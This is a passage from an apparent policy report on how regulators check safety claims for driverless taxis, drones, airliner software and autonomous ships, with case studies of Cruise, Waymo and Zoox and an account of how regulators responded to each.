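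This system depends on NHTSA finding out about problems. Before 2021, the agency often learned of crashes involving automation from news reports or the police. It now has a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes by set deadlines. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS from June to the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

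Regulators can't tell from crash counts which system is safer, because crash reports don't include how far each fleet drove. The reports are more useful for finding specific faults. For example, if three reports describe a company's driverless taxis failing to yield at dusk, NHTSA has a reason to demand the company's data.

Some driverless vehicles can't meet the existing standards because the standards assume a human driver. A taxi without a steering wheel, for example, has no use for a display showing the driver which gear is selected. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed several changes to remove such obstacles, including to the rules on windscreen wipers and brakes.

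Until the standards change, a company can apply for an exemption. Special exemptions cover purposes such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA issued them for more than 460 imported vehicles from 2016 to 2025, and in April 2025 it opened them to vehicles built in the United States, such as Zoox's robotaxis. General exemptions allow commercial use. Before granting a general exemption, NHTSA must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of four legal tests. One test requires the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets the standards.

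An exemption gives NHTSA more control than it has over an ordinary car. NHTSA used to attach conditions to exemptions rarely, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has planned to combine a permanent exemption with "operational authorizations" that it can change. In this kind of staged deployment, a taxi might start at low speed in one district, and NHTSA could permit more as the ADS improves. But a company whose taxis keep their steering wheels and pedals may need no exemption, in which case NHTSA has no such authorization to expand or withhold.

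### Why objective tests and safety cases don't fit together easily

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin writing performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to become one or more federal safety standards. By law, such a standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be "stated in objective terms". Its tests must also let a manufacturer make sure that a vehicle complies.

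Safety standards must be objective because manufacturers certify their own cars. A manufacturer needs to know what counts as passing, and it is unfair to punish the company later because an official has a different opinion. Courts have enforced this requirement. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent part of a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints back to NHTSA because the rule's specification for the test dummy was not objective enough.

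"The taxi shall stop from 50 km/h within 15 metres on a dry track" is an objective requirement, because two engineers testing the same car with good instruments should get the same result. Assessors have to use judgment to decide whether a company has met a requirement such as "The safety case shall show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk." Two competent assessors can read the same case and disagree about whether 2,000 recordings from dusk are enough, and they can't resolve that disagreement by measuring something.

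NHTSA could write objective tests for particular behaviours. To stop companies from preparing for one exact test, it could specify ranges and require the taxi to pass anywhere within them. For example, a dummy might cross at any speed from 0.5 to 3 metres per second. Each run would still have a clear result. But the tests would cover only the situations on NHTSA's list, and a taxi that stopped for every dummy might still fail to recognise a police officer's hand signals.

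NHTSA could also require a company to have a safety case with certain contents. An inspector can check objectively whether the document has a section on driving at dusk, but again needs judgement to decide whether the argument in that section is good, which is what matters. A company could meet this kind of requirement with the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case.

NHTSA has known about the difficulty for years. DLA Piper's *US DOT issues groundbreaking proposals for regulation of automated driving systems* (2020) noted that an earlier proposal assumed conventional standards alone would not be adequate. In December 2024 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing driverless vehicles (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). Applications would have included independent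 assessments of the company's safety processes (NTEA, *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*). This is close to what R185 requires, except that a company could choose not to take part.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027. Binding federal rules will probably contain tests that anyone can repeat, while the broader argument for safety stays voluntary. The US vote for GTR 26 doesn't change this by itself, because NHTSA would still have to turn the regulation's safety-case requirements into rules that satisfy American law.

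### California's permits and Britain's authorisation

American states control who may operate vehicles on their roads, and some require companies to get permission in advance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Each agency can suspend or withdraw its own permission without proving that the vehicle has a defect under federal law. California can therefore stop a fleet while NHTSA is still investigating, but its decision applies only in California.

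Britain will approve the vehicle and continue to regulate the companies behind it. The taxi would first need type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency's current *GB Type Approval Scheme* relies mainly on test reports from technical services. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects R185 to be central to the technical requirements for automated vehicles.

To drive itself on British roads, the taxi needs authorisation as well as type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise it only after deciding that it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle needs a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that takes responsibility for how it drives. Because the taxi has no one on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also look after its journeys. One company could fill both roles.

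After launch, the Act lets the government demand information, impose fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Special inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents, separately from any decision about blame. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it should have disclosed, may be committing a crime. Ministers still have to write much of the detailed regulation, so nobody yet knows how well the scheme will work.

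### What an authority has to take on trust

An authority can check parts of the taxi's safety case itself, but for each part it relies on something it can't easily see.

| Claim | What the authority can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stops in time | Repeat selected track tests | That the tested software is what the fleet will run |
| Late recognitions are rare | Reanalyse a sample of recordings | That the company didn't leave out awkward recordings |
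| The simulator is credible | Compare some simulated and real tests | That it is as accurate in cases nobody compared |
| The company manages risk well | Interview staff and read records | That people behave the same way after the auditor leaves |
| Serious incidents are rare | Compare reports with police and hospital data | That the company reports near misses, which nobody else may have seen |

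With more access, the authority would have to trust the company less. It could ask for raw data from randomly chosen days, check that the software on a taxi in the street matches the approved version, and talk to engineers without their managers present. These checks require staff who understand machine learning, statistics and safety engineering, and companies compete for the same people. An authority with three such specialists can examine a few claims in depth but can't repeat years of work by hundreds of engineers, so its choice of which claims to examine may matter more than anything else it does.

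If the taxi company buys its ADS from a specialist supplier, it may not have the source code or training data. The 2026 EU amendment makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that its suppliers meet the safety management requirements, for example through contracts. Britain has looked at letting authorities approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, which would allow an independent audit of the supplier and avoid repeating the work for each car model. The British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

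Independence is also a matter of degree. A technical service doesn't build the taxi, but it is often a commercial organisation that charges the manufacturer and wants to be hired again. The authority can reduce this pressure by choosing the assessor itself or rechecking a sample of reports. Government officials from Canada, France and Japan co-chair the UN workshops on implementing the new rules, but the workshops' secretaries come from the international carmakers' association and the association of the German TÜV inspection companies. Both associations know the subject well and have a commercial interest in how demanding the assessments become.

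Confidentiality limits how well outsiders can check the authority's work. Companies have good reasons to protect their source code and to hide weaknesses that an attacker could use. NHTSA publishes crash reports, but companies can ask it to keep business information confidential if they justify the request. If an authority approves the taxi and keeps the whole safety case secret, the public has to trust both the company and the authority. An authority could protect trade secrets and still publish which claims it tested, how often its results differed from the company's, and which doubts remained when it approved the taxi.

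## How do aviation, drone and shipping regulators check such claims?

Suppose the taxi company also wants to deliver parcels by drone. A drone usually needs authorisation from the national aviation authority to fly over a European town beyond its pilot's sight. The operator normally supports its application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the method, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted. JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities, but companies help write its guidance. A Swiss regulator and an employee of the drone delivery company Wing jointly led the team responsible for the main text.

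### Two grades for each requirement

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) explains that SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. This target, which excludes injuries, is meant to ensure that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

The operator first assesses the drone's size and speed, the number of people below, and the chance of meeting other aircraft. These determine a level from I to VI, called the "specific assurance and integrity level" or SAIL. EASA links SAIL IV to at most one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours, SAIL V to one in 100,000 and SAIL VI to one in a million. Its example for SAIL III implies one in 1,000.

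The SAIL then determines how well the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives. SORA grades each objective twice. Integrity is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance is how well somebody has shown that it does. The fifth objective, on the reliability of the drone's design, has these grades:

| Grade | Integrity | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SAIL III) | Likely failures create as little hazard as possible | The designer analyses the hazards and signs a statement of compliance |
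| Medium (SAIL IV) | The design also includes a strategy to detect and manage dangerous failures | The designer follows an accepted standard, and EASA verifies the design |
| High (SAIL V and VI) | No single failure can be catastrophic, and catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable" | EASA issues a type certificate |

The overall grade, which EASA calls robustness, is the lower of the integrity and assurance grades. Suppose the company's drone can detect and manage its own failures, which earns medium integrity, but the only assurance is the designer's signed statement. Its robustness is low, so the drone can fly at SAIL III but not at SAIL IV. The company could raise the grade by having EASA verify the drone, but not by improving the design. A drone with low integrity would have low robustness even if EASA verified it, and only a better design would raise its grade.

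This rule prevents a company from using more paperwork to make up for a weak design, or an impressive design to make up for missing evidence. It also separates how safe the drone is from how sure anyone can be of its safety.

### Declarations, flight hours and outside assessors

Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design. EASA's *Medium robustness airworthiness requirements* directs SAIL III designers to published methods and declaration forms. The authority can ask for the evidence later, but a drone could enter service before anyone outside the company has examined its design.

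That is easier to accept for a drone than for a taxi. If a SAIL III drone loses control once in 1,000 hours, it can meet the target of one death per million hours only if no more than one in 1,000 of those losses of control kills someone. Most of the safety therefore comes from where the drone flies and what happens when it falls. If the operator underestimates how many people are below, even a reliable drone may miss the target.

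Britain involves independent assessors earlier. Under the UK CAA's *OA applications at SAIL 3 and above*, they examine the evidence for certain objectives from SAIL III, in some cases even where the operator needs only low robustness.

An operator can also support some claims with test flights, and EASA considers 3,000 flight hours suitable for SAIL III. The formula for death-free miles may explain this figure. To show with 95% confidence that a drone loses control less than once in 1,000 hours, the operator needs about 3/0.001, or 3,000, hours without this happening. SAIL IV would take 30,000 hours and SAIL V 300,000, or 34 years of non-stop flying for one drone. EASA considers this approach infeasible at SAIL V and VI.

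Even 3,000 test hours may not be enough. UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* warns that if a loss of control leads to a design change, the operator may have to repeat some or all of the tests. It adds that test hours can't accurately assess some software, which needs other kinds of analysis.

Later reviewers may disagree with an approval. Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) describes drone operators, mostly in humanitarian work, that obtained approval under SORA and then faced audits under a separate industry scheme. The two processes often produced conflicting risk assessments and recommendations.

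### Tracing airliner software to its requirements

Regulators widely accept a standard called DO-178C for software on airliners. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have, and this determines the software's design assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition must affect a decision by itself |
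| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Like an ASIL, the level doesn't measure how often the software fails.

Much of the required work is tracing between requirements and code. Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing may deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle. An engineer can trace that requirement to the code that implements it. Level A requires at least three tests of that decision: one with both conditions true and two with only one true. Engineers also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without a matching requirement might do something nobody wanted.

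Tracing doesn't work for a neural network that recognises runways. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and the behaviour comes from perhaps millions of numbers set by training. Nobody can point to the numbers that meet the requirement to recognise a runway in haze, or show that none of them causes unwanted behaviour. Measuring how much of the code has run doesn't help either. One photograph may run every line and take both branches of every simple decision, but that is almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one.

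### What would replace tracing?

EASA's main proposal is "learning assurance", which it introduced in its 2020 roadmap for AI. Since engineers can't trace requirements to individual numbers in the network, they control the data and the training instead. They define the operating conditions, specify data that cover them, and give evidence that the data are complete and representative. After training the model, they test it on data not used in training. They test it again on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model to run there can change its outputs.

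Like AMLAS, this process should catch a dataset with too few images taken at dusk. But it can't show that failures are as rare as they must be on airliners. Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes at most one error in a billion images would take about three billion independent test images without an error.

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

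The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency wants to begin with uses where a mistake would do little harm and apply what it learns to more critical ones. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so a company can't obtain approval by complying with it.

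SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning (SAE's ARP6983 and EUROCAE's ED-324) since 2019. It was still a draft when EASA made its 2025 proposal. The first edition is meant for models that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze before use.

These documents agree on a lot, including the importance of data and the need to start with frozen models, but none offers a proven way to certify a learned component whose failure alone could destroy an airliner.

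### A simple monitor for a complex component

Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem by limiting what the learned component can do. A simple monitor checks each command, or the aircraft's position and speed, against fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional methods, so the safety case relies less on the learned component.

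SORA allows something similar for keeping a drone in its permitted area. At medium and high robustness, no single failure may let the drone fly beyond a buffer zone on the ground. EASA suggests an independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its permitted volume of air. A serious fault in the navigation software would then not be enough by itself to send the drone beyond the buffer.

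This approach can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the navigation software would send the drone out of its area once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the drone escapes once in 10 million hours. Showing that rate directly would take about 30 million flight hours. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 flight hours for the software and 30,000 trials for the monitor. Engineers could run many of those trials on a test bench.

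But the monitor can only act on what it senses. If jamming of the satellite signal gives the monitor the wrong position in 1% of the dangerous cases, those cases alone produce one escape in 100,000 hours, 100 times the calculated rate. Making the monitor perfect in all other cases would hardly improve the result. If the navigation software relies on the same signal, jamming may also send the drone off course, so the navigation and monitor failures aren't independent.

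The limits themselves can be incomplete. A boundary on a map protects people outside it, but not a person on a balcony inside it. The F-16 fighter has a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system compares the flight path with a stored terrain map, which doesn't show other aircraft.

The backup also needs enough time and space. EASA's simplest rule requires a buffer at least as wide as the drone's maximum permitted height, so a drone limited to 100 metres needs a buffer of at least 100 metres. If it loses power at that height while flying at 20 metres per second, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands about 90 metres away, ignoring air resistance, which is within a 100-metre buffer. If the monitor takes one second to react, the drone lands about 110 metres away, outside the buffer. At medium and high robustness, EASA therefore requires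 operators to account for delays, wind and likely failures.

The taxi is a harder case for runtime assurance. A monitor could use lidar to brake for any solid object in the taxi's path, which would help with the person in the dark coat. But it would also need to predict whether the person on the kerb is about to step out, and nobody can reduce that to a few simple limits. A more capable monitor would need learned components, and engineers would have to show that those work too. A cautious monitor could also brake so often that the company turned it off. Runtime assurance works best for hazards that engineers can define with a few measurements, such as height, speed and distance from a boundary.

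### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force in 2032, after governments have gained experience with the voluntary one.

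IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires an autonomous ship to be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This resembles the railway criterion GAMAB, but the code gives no accident rate or method for making the comparison. The owner or builder must agree on the details with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

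Approval has five steps, which can overlap:

1. The applicant describes what the ship will do and identifies its main risks.
2. The flag state reviews a fuller design, risk assessment and test plan.
3. The applicant tests the systems, in simulation and at sea.
4. The flag state checks that the evidence meets the agreed criteria.
5. The ship operates under any conditions attached to its approval, and the applicant repeats the affected parts of the risk assessment if something important changes.

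The flag state must accept the tests of individual systems and any simulation results before it can issue a provisional certificate for sea trials. The certificate is limited to a stated area and period. Simulation can supplement full-scale testing but shouldn't replace it.

The code distinguishes the limits of each system from those of the whole ship. If fog blocks a camera's view but the ship can still navigate safely by radar, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue. If the ship can no longer stay within its overall limits, it must enter a predefined "fallback state", perhaps by holding its position. A stationary ship can be a hazard in a busy strait, so the applicant has to assess the risks of the fallback too. Some ships may need several independent fallbacks.

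A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene when necessary. Intervention is more realistic at sea than in a taxi because there is more time. Two ships six nautical miles apart, closing at a combined 30 knots, have 12 minutes before they meet, while a taxi at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in under three seconds. But the 12 minutes help only if somebody notices the danger, and a person watching a screen for hours can lose concentration, as Uber's operator did. The code also accounts for limited attention. If a shore centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review its approval.

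The requirements for software are much vaguer. Software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but the code doesn't define how much explanation is enough. A flag state could read this as ruling out most neural networks, or it could accept a general description of how they work.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* also records a concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships. Flag states can delegate surveys and certification to organisations they recognise, usually classification societies, which set technical standards for ships. Shipowners typically pay these societies, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a carmaker pays a technical service.

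### A worked example for maritime AI

Flag states will need more specific evidence than the code describes. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) proposes combining IEC 61508 with IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety. Engineers would use IEC 61508 to determine how much the ship must reduce each risk, and TR 5469 to help show that an AI component can contribute to that reduction.

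IEC TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes:

- **Class 1:** existing safety standards are enough, as for a fixed set of rules.
- **Class 2:** engineers need additional methods, as for a trained camera system with a backup.
- **Class 3:** no known methods are adequate, as for a controller that keeps learning at sea.

Barker and colleagues advise against relying on Class 3 technology alone for safety. Engineers may be able to move a system into a lower class by stopping it from learning in service, adding a simpler system that checks its decisions, or providing a safe fallback.

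One example is a ship that uses a neural network to identify other vessels in camera images. The network doesn't learn at sea, and radar provides a second source of information, so it belongs to Class 2. The ship acts on the results without human approval, which calls for more rigour than if the network only advised a crew. The engineers specify the types of vessel, weather and background that the training images must include, write rules for labelling them, and have independent people check a sample of the labels.

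This turns a vague demand for good data into items an assessor can inspect. But the example gives no minimum number of images and no limit on how often the network may miss a small boat. An applicant could address every item and still have too few images of fishing boats in fog. The example also omits the hardest step, which is connecting the quality of the data to the failure rate that a SIL requires. Barker and colleagues present their method as one part of a safety case and acknowledge that it needs more practical guidance.

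They also recommend starting with close human supervision in easy waters, then relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates, much like staged deployment on the road.

### How these checks compare with those for cars

| | Driverless cars | Airliners | Drones under SORA | Ships under the IMO code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Required under R185; US makers certify their own vehicles | Required | Required for the operation; design checks depend on the SAIL | Required where the flag state applies the code |
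| Operating limits | Roads, speeds, weather and light | Certified flight limits | A defined volume of air and a buffer on the ground | Limits for the whole ship and for each system |
| Outside review | Authority or technical service; none before sale in the US | Aviation authority, with some work delegated | From a signed statement to a full EASA certificate | Flag state or an organisation it recognises |
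| Changes in service | Frequent software updates | Approval of design changes | Regular checks against the authorised configuration | New survey after major changes |

The main advantage drones have over driverless taxis is that their operators can choose an operating volume with few people in it. They can route the drone over fields, add a buffer and end the flight if it strays. A taxi's ODD limits its speed and keeps it out of bad weather, but still includes pedestrians. The taxi company therefore needs much stronger evidence about perception than a company whose drone rarely flies over anyone.

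Shipping rules do more to make each country judge for itself. If a ship moves to another country's register, its certificate under the code lapses, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. Unlike mutual recognition under R185, this gives a second authority a chance to find a mistake, but it helps little if that authority lacks the expertise or hires the same organisation to recheck the ship.

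All three industries are wary of software that changes itself in service, but they differ in how readily they accept new versions from the manufacturer. Suppose engineers discover that a detector misses people at dusk. A taxi company may be able to retrain it and update the fleet within weeks, but passengers may then depend on software that no authority has examined. An airliner manufacturer would usually need approval before making a comparable change, and if the danger is serious enough, it has to restrict or ground the aircraft until the change is approved.

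## What have recent approvals and failures shown about these checks?

Once a car is in service, nearly every check on it depends on the company telling the authority what has happened. This reporting failed in San Francisco in October 2023.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, ran over her. KQED reported that it then tried to pull over because it had detected a collision. It had not detected that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 6 metres.

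Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But a safety argument for this rule needs a side claim that nobody is under the car or in front of it. The taxi had no adequate way to establish that, which is an insufficiency of performance under ISO 21448, and it moved anyway, which is an insufficiency of specification. Engineers can foresee that a car that has just hit someone may have a person beneath it, even though this crash began in an unusual way and Cruise told KQED that it was an "extremely rare event".

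Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's later suspension order, Cruise did not disclose at this meeting that the taxi had made a pullover manoeuvre, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The DMV learned of the manoeuvre from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its reasons were that the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and, in its order on the deployment permit, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

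Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets the terms, according to Claims Journal (2024).

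Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, had reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff tried to play the full video to regulators. A poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise then told them about the dragging. This makes the omission look less like a plan to hide the video, but the regulators were just as badly informed. A rule requiring the company to hand over the recorded data within a day would have protected them from both a dishonest presentation and a bad connection.

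The omission came to light within days because other people had their own records. A serious injury at a busy junction involves police, firefighters and a hospital, whereas a near miss may leave a record only on the company's computers. Suppose companies leave something important out of one report in 20, and outsiders can expose 90% of the omissions about serious crashes but only 1% of those about near misses. Among 1,000 reports of each kind, there would be 50 omissions about crashes and 50 about near misses. Regulators would learn of 45 of those about crashes and probably none about near misses. The Cruise case is therefore good evidence that omissions happen, but not of how common they are.

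The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits because of one dangerous behaviour and one misleading account. It did not need to prove that Cruise's taxis were more dangerous than human drivers, and the case doesn't show that they were. The power to suspend permits probably mattered more than the fine. Cruise stopped all its operations for a time, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

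### Waymo: a good average and some bad habits

Waymo's taxis have had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They have also repeatedly made mistakes that would cause a learner to fail a driving test.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In November 2025, Austin's school district told Waymo that its taxis had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software to address the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December, which for a driverless fleet usually means a formal notice and a software update. Its recalls in 2025 and 2026 also covered taxis that drove into construction zones. By July 2026, Carrier Management (2026) had listed both behaviours among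 the robotaxi problems that had worried the public and led to recalls.

Mistakes such as passing a stopped school bus barely affect a crash rate. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis passes stopped school buses 20 times a year, and one pass in 1,000 hits a child. The expected number of injured children is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Waymo's published record contains about 183 injury crashes, so nobody could find this risk by studying the total. But if the fleet grew 50-fold with the same software, it would hit a child about once a year.

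Counting illegal passes directly is much quicker. To show with 95% confidence that new software illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without such a pass. A large fleet could collect these in ordinary service, and the company could add simulations and staged tests with a real bus. The taxis' own records may miss some failures, as with late recognitions of pedestrians, but cameras on the school district's buses gave the district a count that did not depend on what Waymo's software had detected.

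Monitoring found the problem before anyone reported an injured child, but it is less clear that it worked soon enough. Austin's figures suggest that Waymo's first fix was incomplete and that the company learned this partly from outsiders. An authority that accepts a fix should therefore ask how many relevant encounters the vehicles have had since the update, as well as what the engineers changed.

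Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its taxis running on city streets. By 30 November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

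The 82% figure doesn't cover these incidents, because Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. Errors are also more dangerous at freeway speeds. Brakes that stop a car from 50 km/h in 15 metres need about 66 metres from 105 km/h. If an error delays braking by 30 metres, a road worker standing in the closed lane may survive on a city street, but on a freeway the car would reach the worker at a much higher speed.

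California barred Waymo's freeway rides, which shows one way to protect people while a software problem is being fixed. Engineers may need weeks to find and test a fix, but narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself) protects people the same day. California could do this without waiting for a crash. In other states, freeway rides stopped only because Waymo chose to stop them.

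The bus and freeway incidents don't show that Waymo's cars make these mistakes more often than people do. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks, and a fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses and road closures each group encountered. But a regulator can object without this comparison, because a competent and careful driver does not drive around a police roadblock. In response to such mishaps, the US government is developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

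### What NHTSA decided about Zoox

In 2022, Amazon-owned Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every federal safety standard. NHTSA inspected the vehicle and found apparent violations. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA exempted Zoox's demonstration vehicles, required the company to remove or cover all statements that the vehicle complied, and closed its investigation. Zoox and NHTSA took three years to settle whether a vehicle without a brake pedal met the standards, even though self-certification is supposed to work because the standards are objective.

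Later that month Zoox applied for a general exemption so that it could charge passengers. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox asked NHTSA to waive parts of eight standards, on defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, windows and two kinds of occupant protection. Zoox supplied nine appendices of supporting material, and NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, the ADS and the company's operations.

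NHTSA could therefore see evidence about the driving software. The public got redacted versions because Zoox asked to keep parts of its material confidential. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject the application because it lacked comprehensive, transparent and verifiable safety information.

NHTSA granted the exemption at the end of July 2026. It lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to NHTSA (2026), full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle with an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle.

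The finding on "overall" safety compares the taxi with a vehicle that meets the federal standards. None of those standards sets how well an ADS must drive, so the finding doesn't cover the taxi's driving. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the notice's statement that NHTSA has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. An ordinary car with the same driving software and an unused steering wheel could comply with every standard without anyone at NHTSA examining the software. Zoox's taxi had to be as safe as that car, which is a different benchmark from a competent and careful human driver.

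So the finding covers slightly more than the eight standards, because it compares whole vehicles, but it doesn't establish that the software drives safely. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, made a similar distinction in an interview carried by Carrier Management. He said the taxi's systems exceed what the waived standards would require, but the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately.

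NHTSA sets conditions in its "operational authorizations" and can update them through public letters. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* and Carrier Management describe the first set.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weather | No driving in adverse weather |
| Passengers | No children under eight travelling alone |
| Remote help | Trained assistants, based in the United States, available at all times |
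| Service area | Zoox publishes maps of where its vehicles operate |
| Design changes | Zoox tells NHTSA about major software and hardware releases |
| Monthly reports | ADS disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations |
| Incidents | Crash data, video and police reports within set periods |
| Emergencies | NHTSA can order every vehicle to stop operating |

Some of these conditions address the weaknesses seen in the Cruise and Waymo cases. NHTSA will routinely receive crash video, and monthly counts of lane departures should reveal a problem sooner than injuries would. The agency still depends on Zoox to record and count the events correctly.

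The conditions also matter because the fleet can grow much faster than the evidence about it. RAND calculates that a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time of the grant, and if each drove 6,000 kilometres a month, they would cover that distance in about ten months. A fleet of 2,500 would take less than two weeks. NHTSA can hold the fleet back until the early evidence is good, or let it expand and get the evidence sooner. Baker Donelson describes the agency's power to change, suspend or revoke an authorization as discretionary, so NHTSA can respond to problems that nobody predicted but isn't committed to act at any particular result.

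On 16 July, just before the grant, NHTSA acknowledged a Zoox recall over a known insufficiency. Its letter was headed *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). Zoox was updating all 105 vehicles, after NHTSA had written to the industry about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The quick recall suggests that regulatory pressure can work. It also shows how little the exemption's main finding covers, because a taxi that can't detect smoke can still match a compliant vehicle on brakes, lights and windows.

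The exemption is too recent to show whether Zoox's taxis are safe in commercial service, or whether NHTSA would order a popular service off the road. NHTSA plans to rewrite the standards that assume a human driver, and says in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. Without an exemption, NHTSA would have nothing to attach these conditions to. Axios reports that Tesla expects to launch its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, by certifying the car itself rather than seeking an exemption.

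Federal standards for the driving itself would fill the gap, if they arrive in time. NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them, and Morrison expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. The planned rulemaking would begin by asking the public how to assess an ADS, according to the Office of Management and Budget. A draft House bill would instead require makers of automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to write a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, a comparison missing from the Zoox decision. Baker Donelson says efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

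### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

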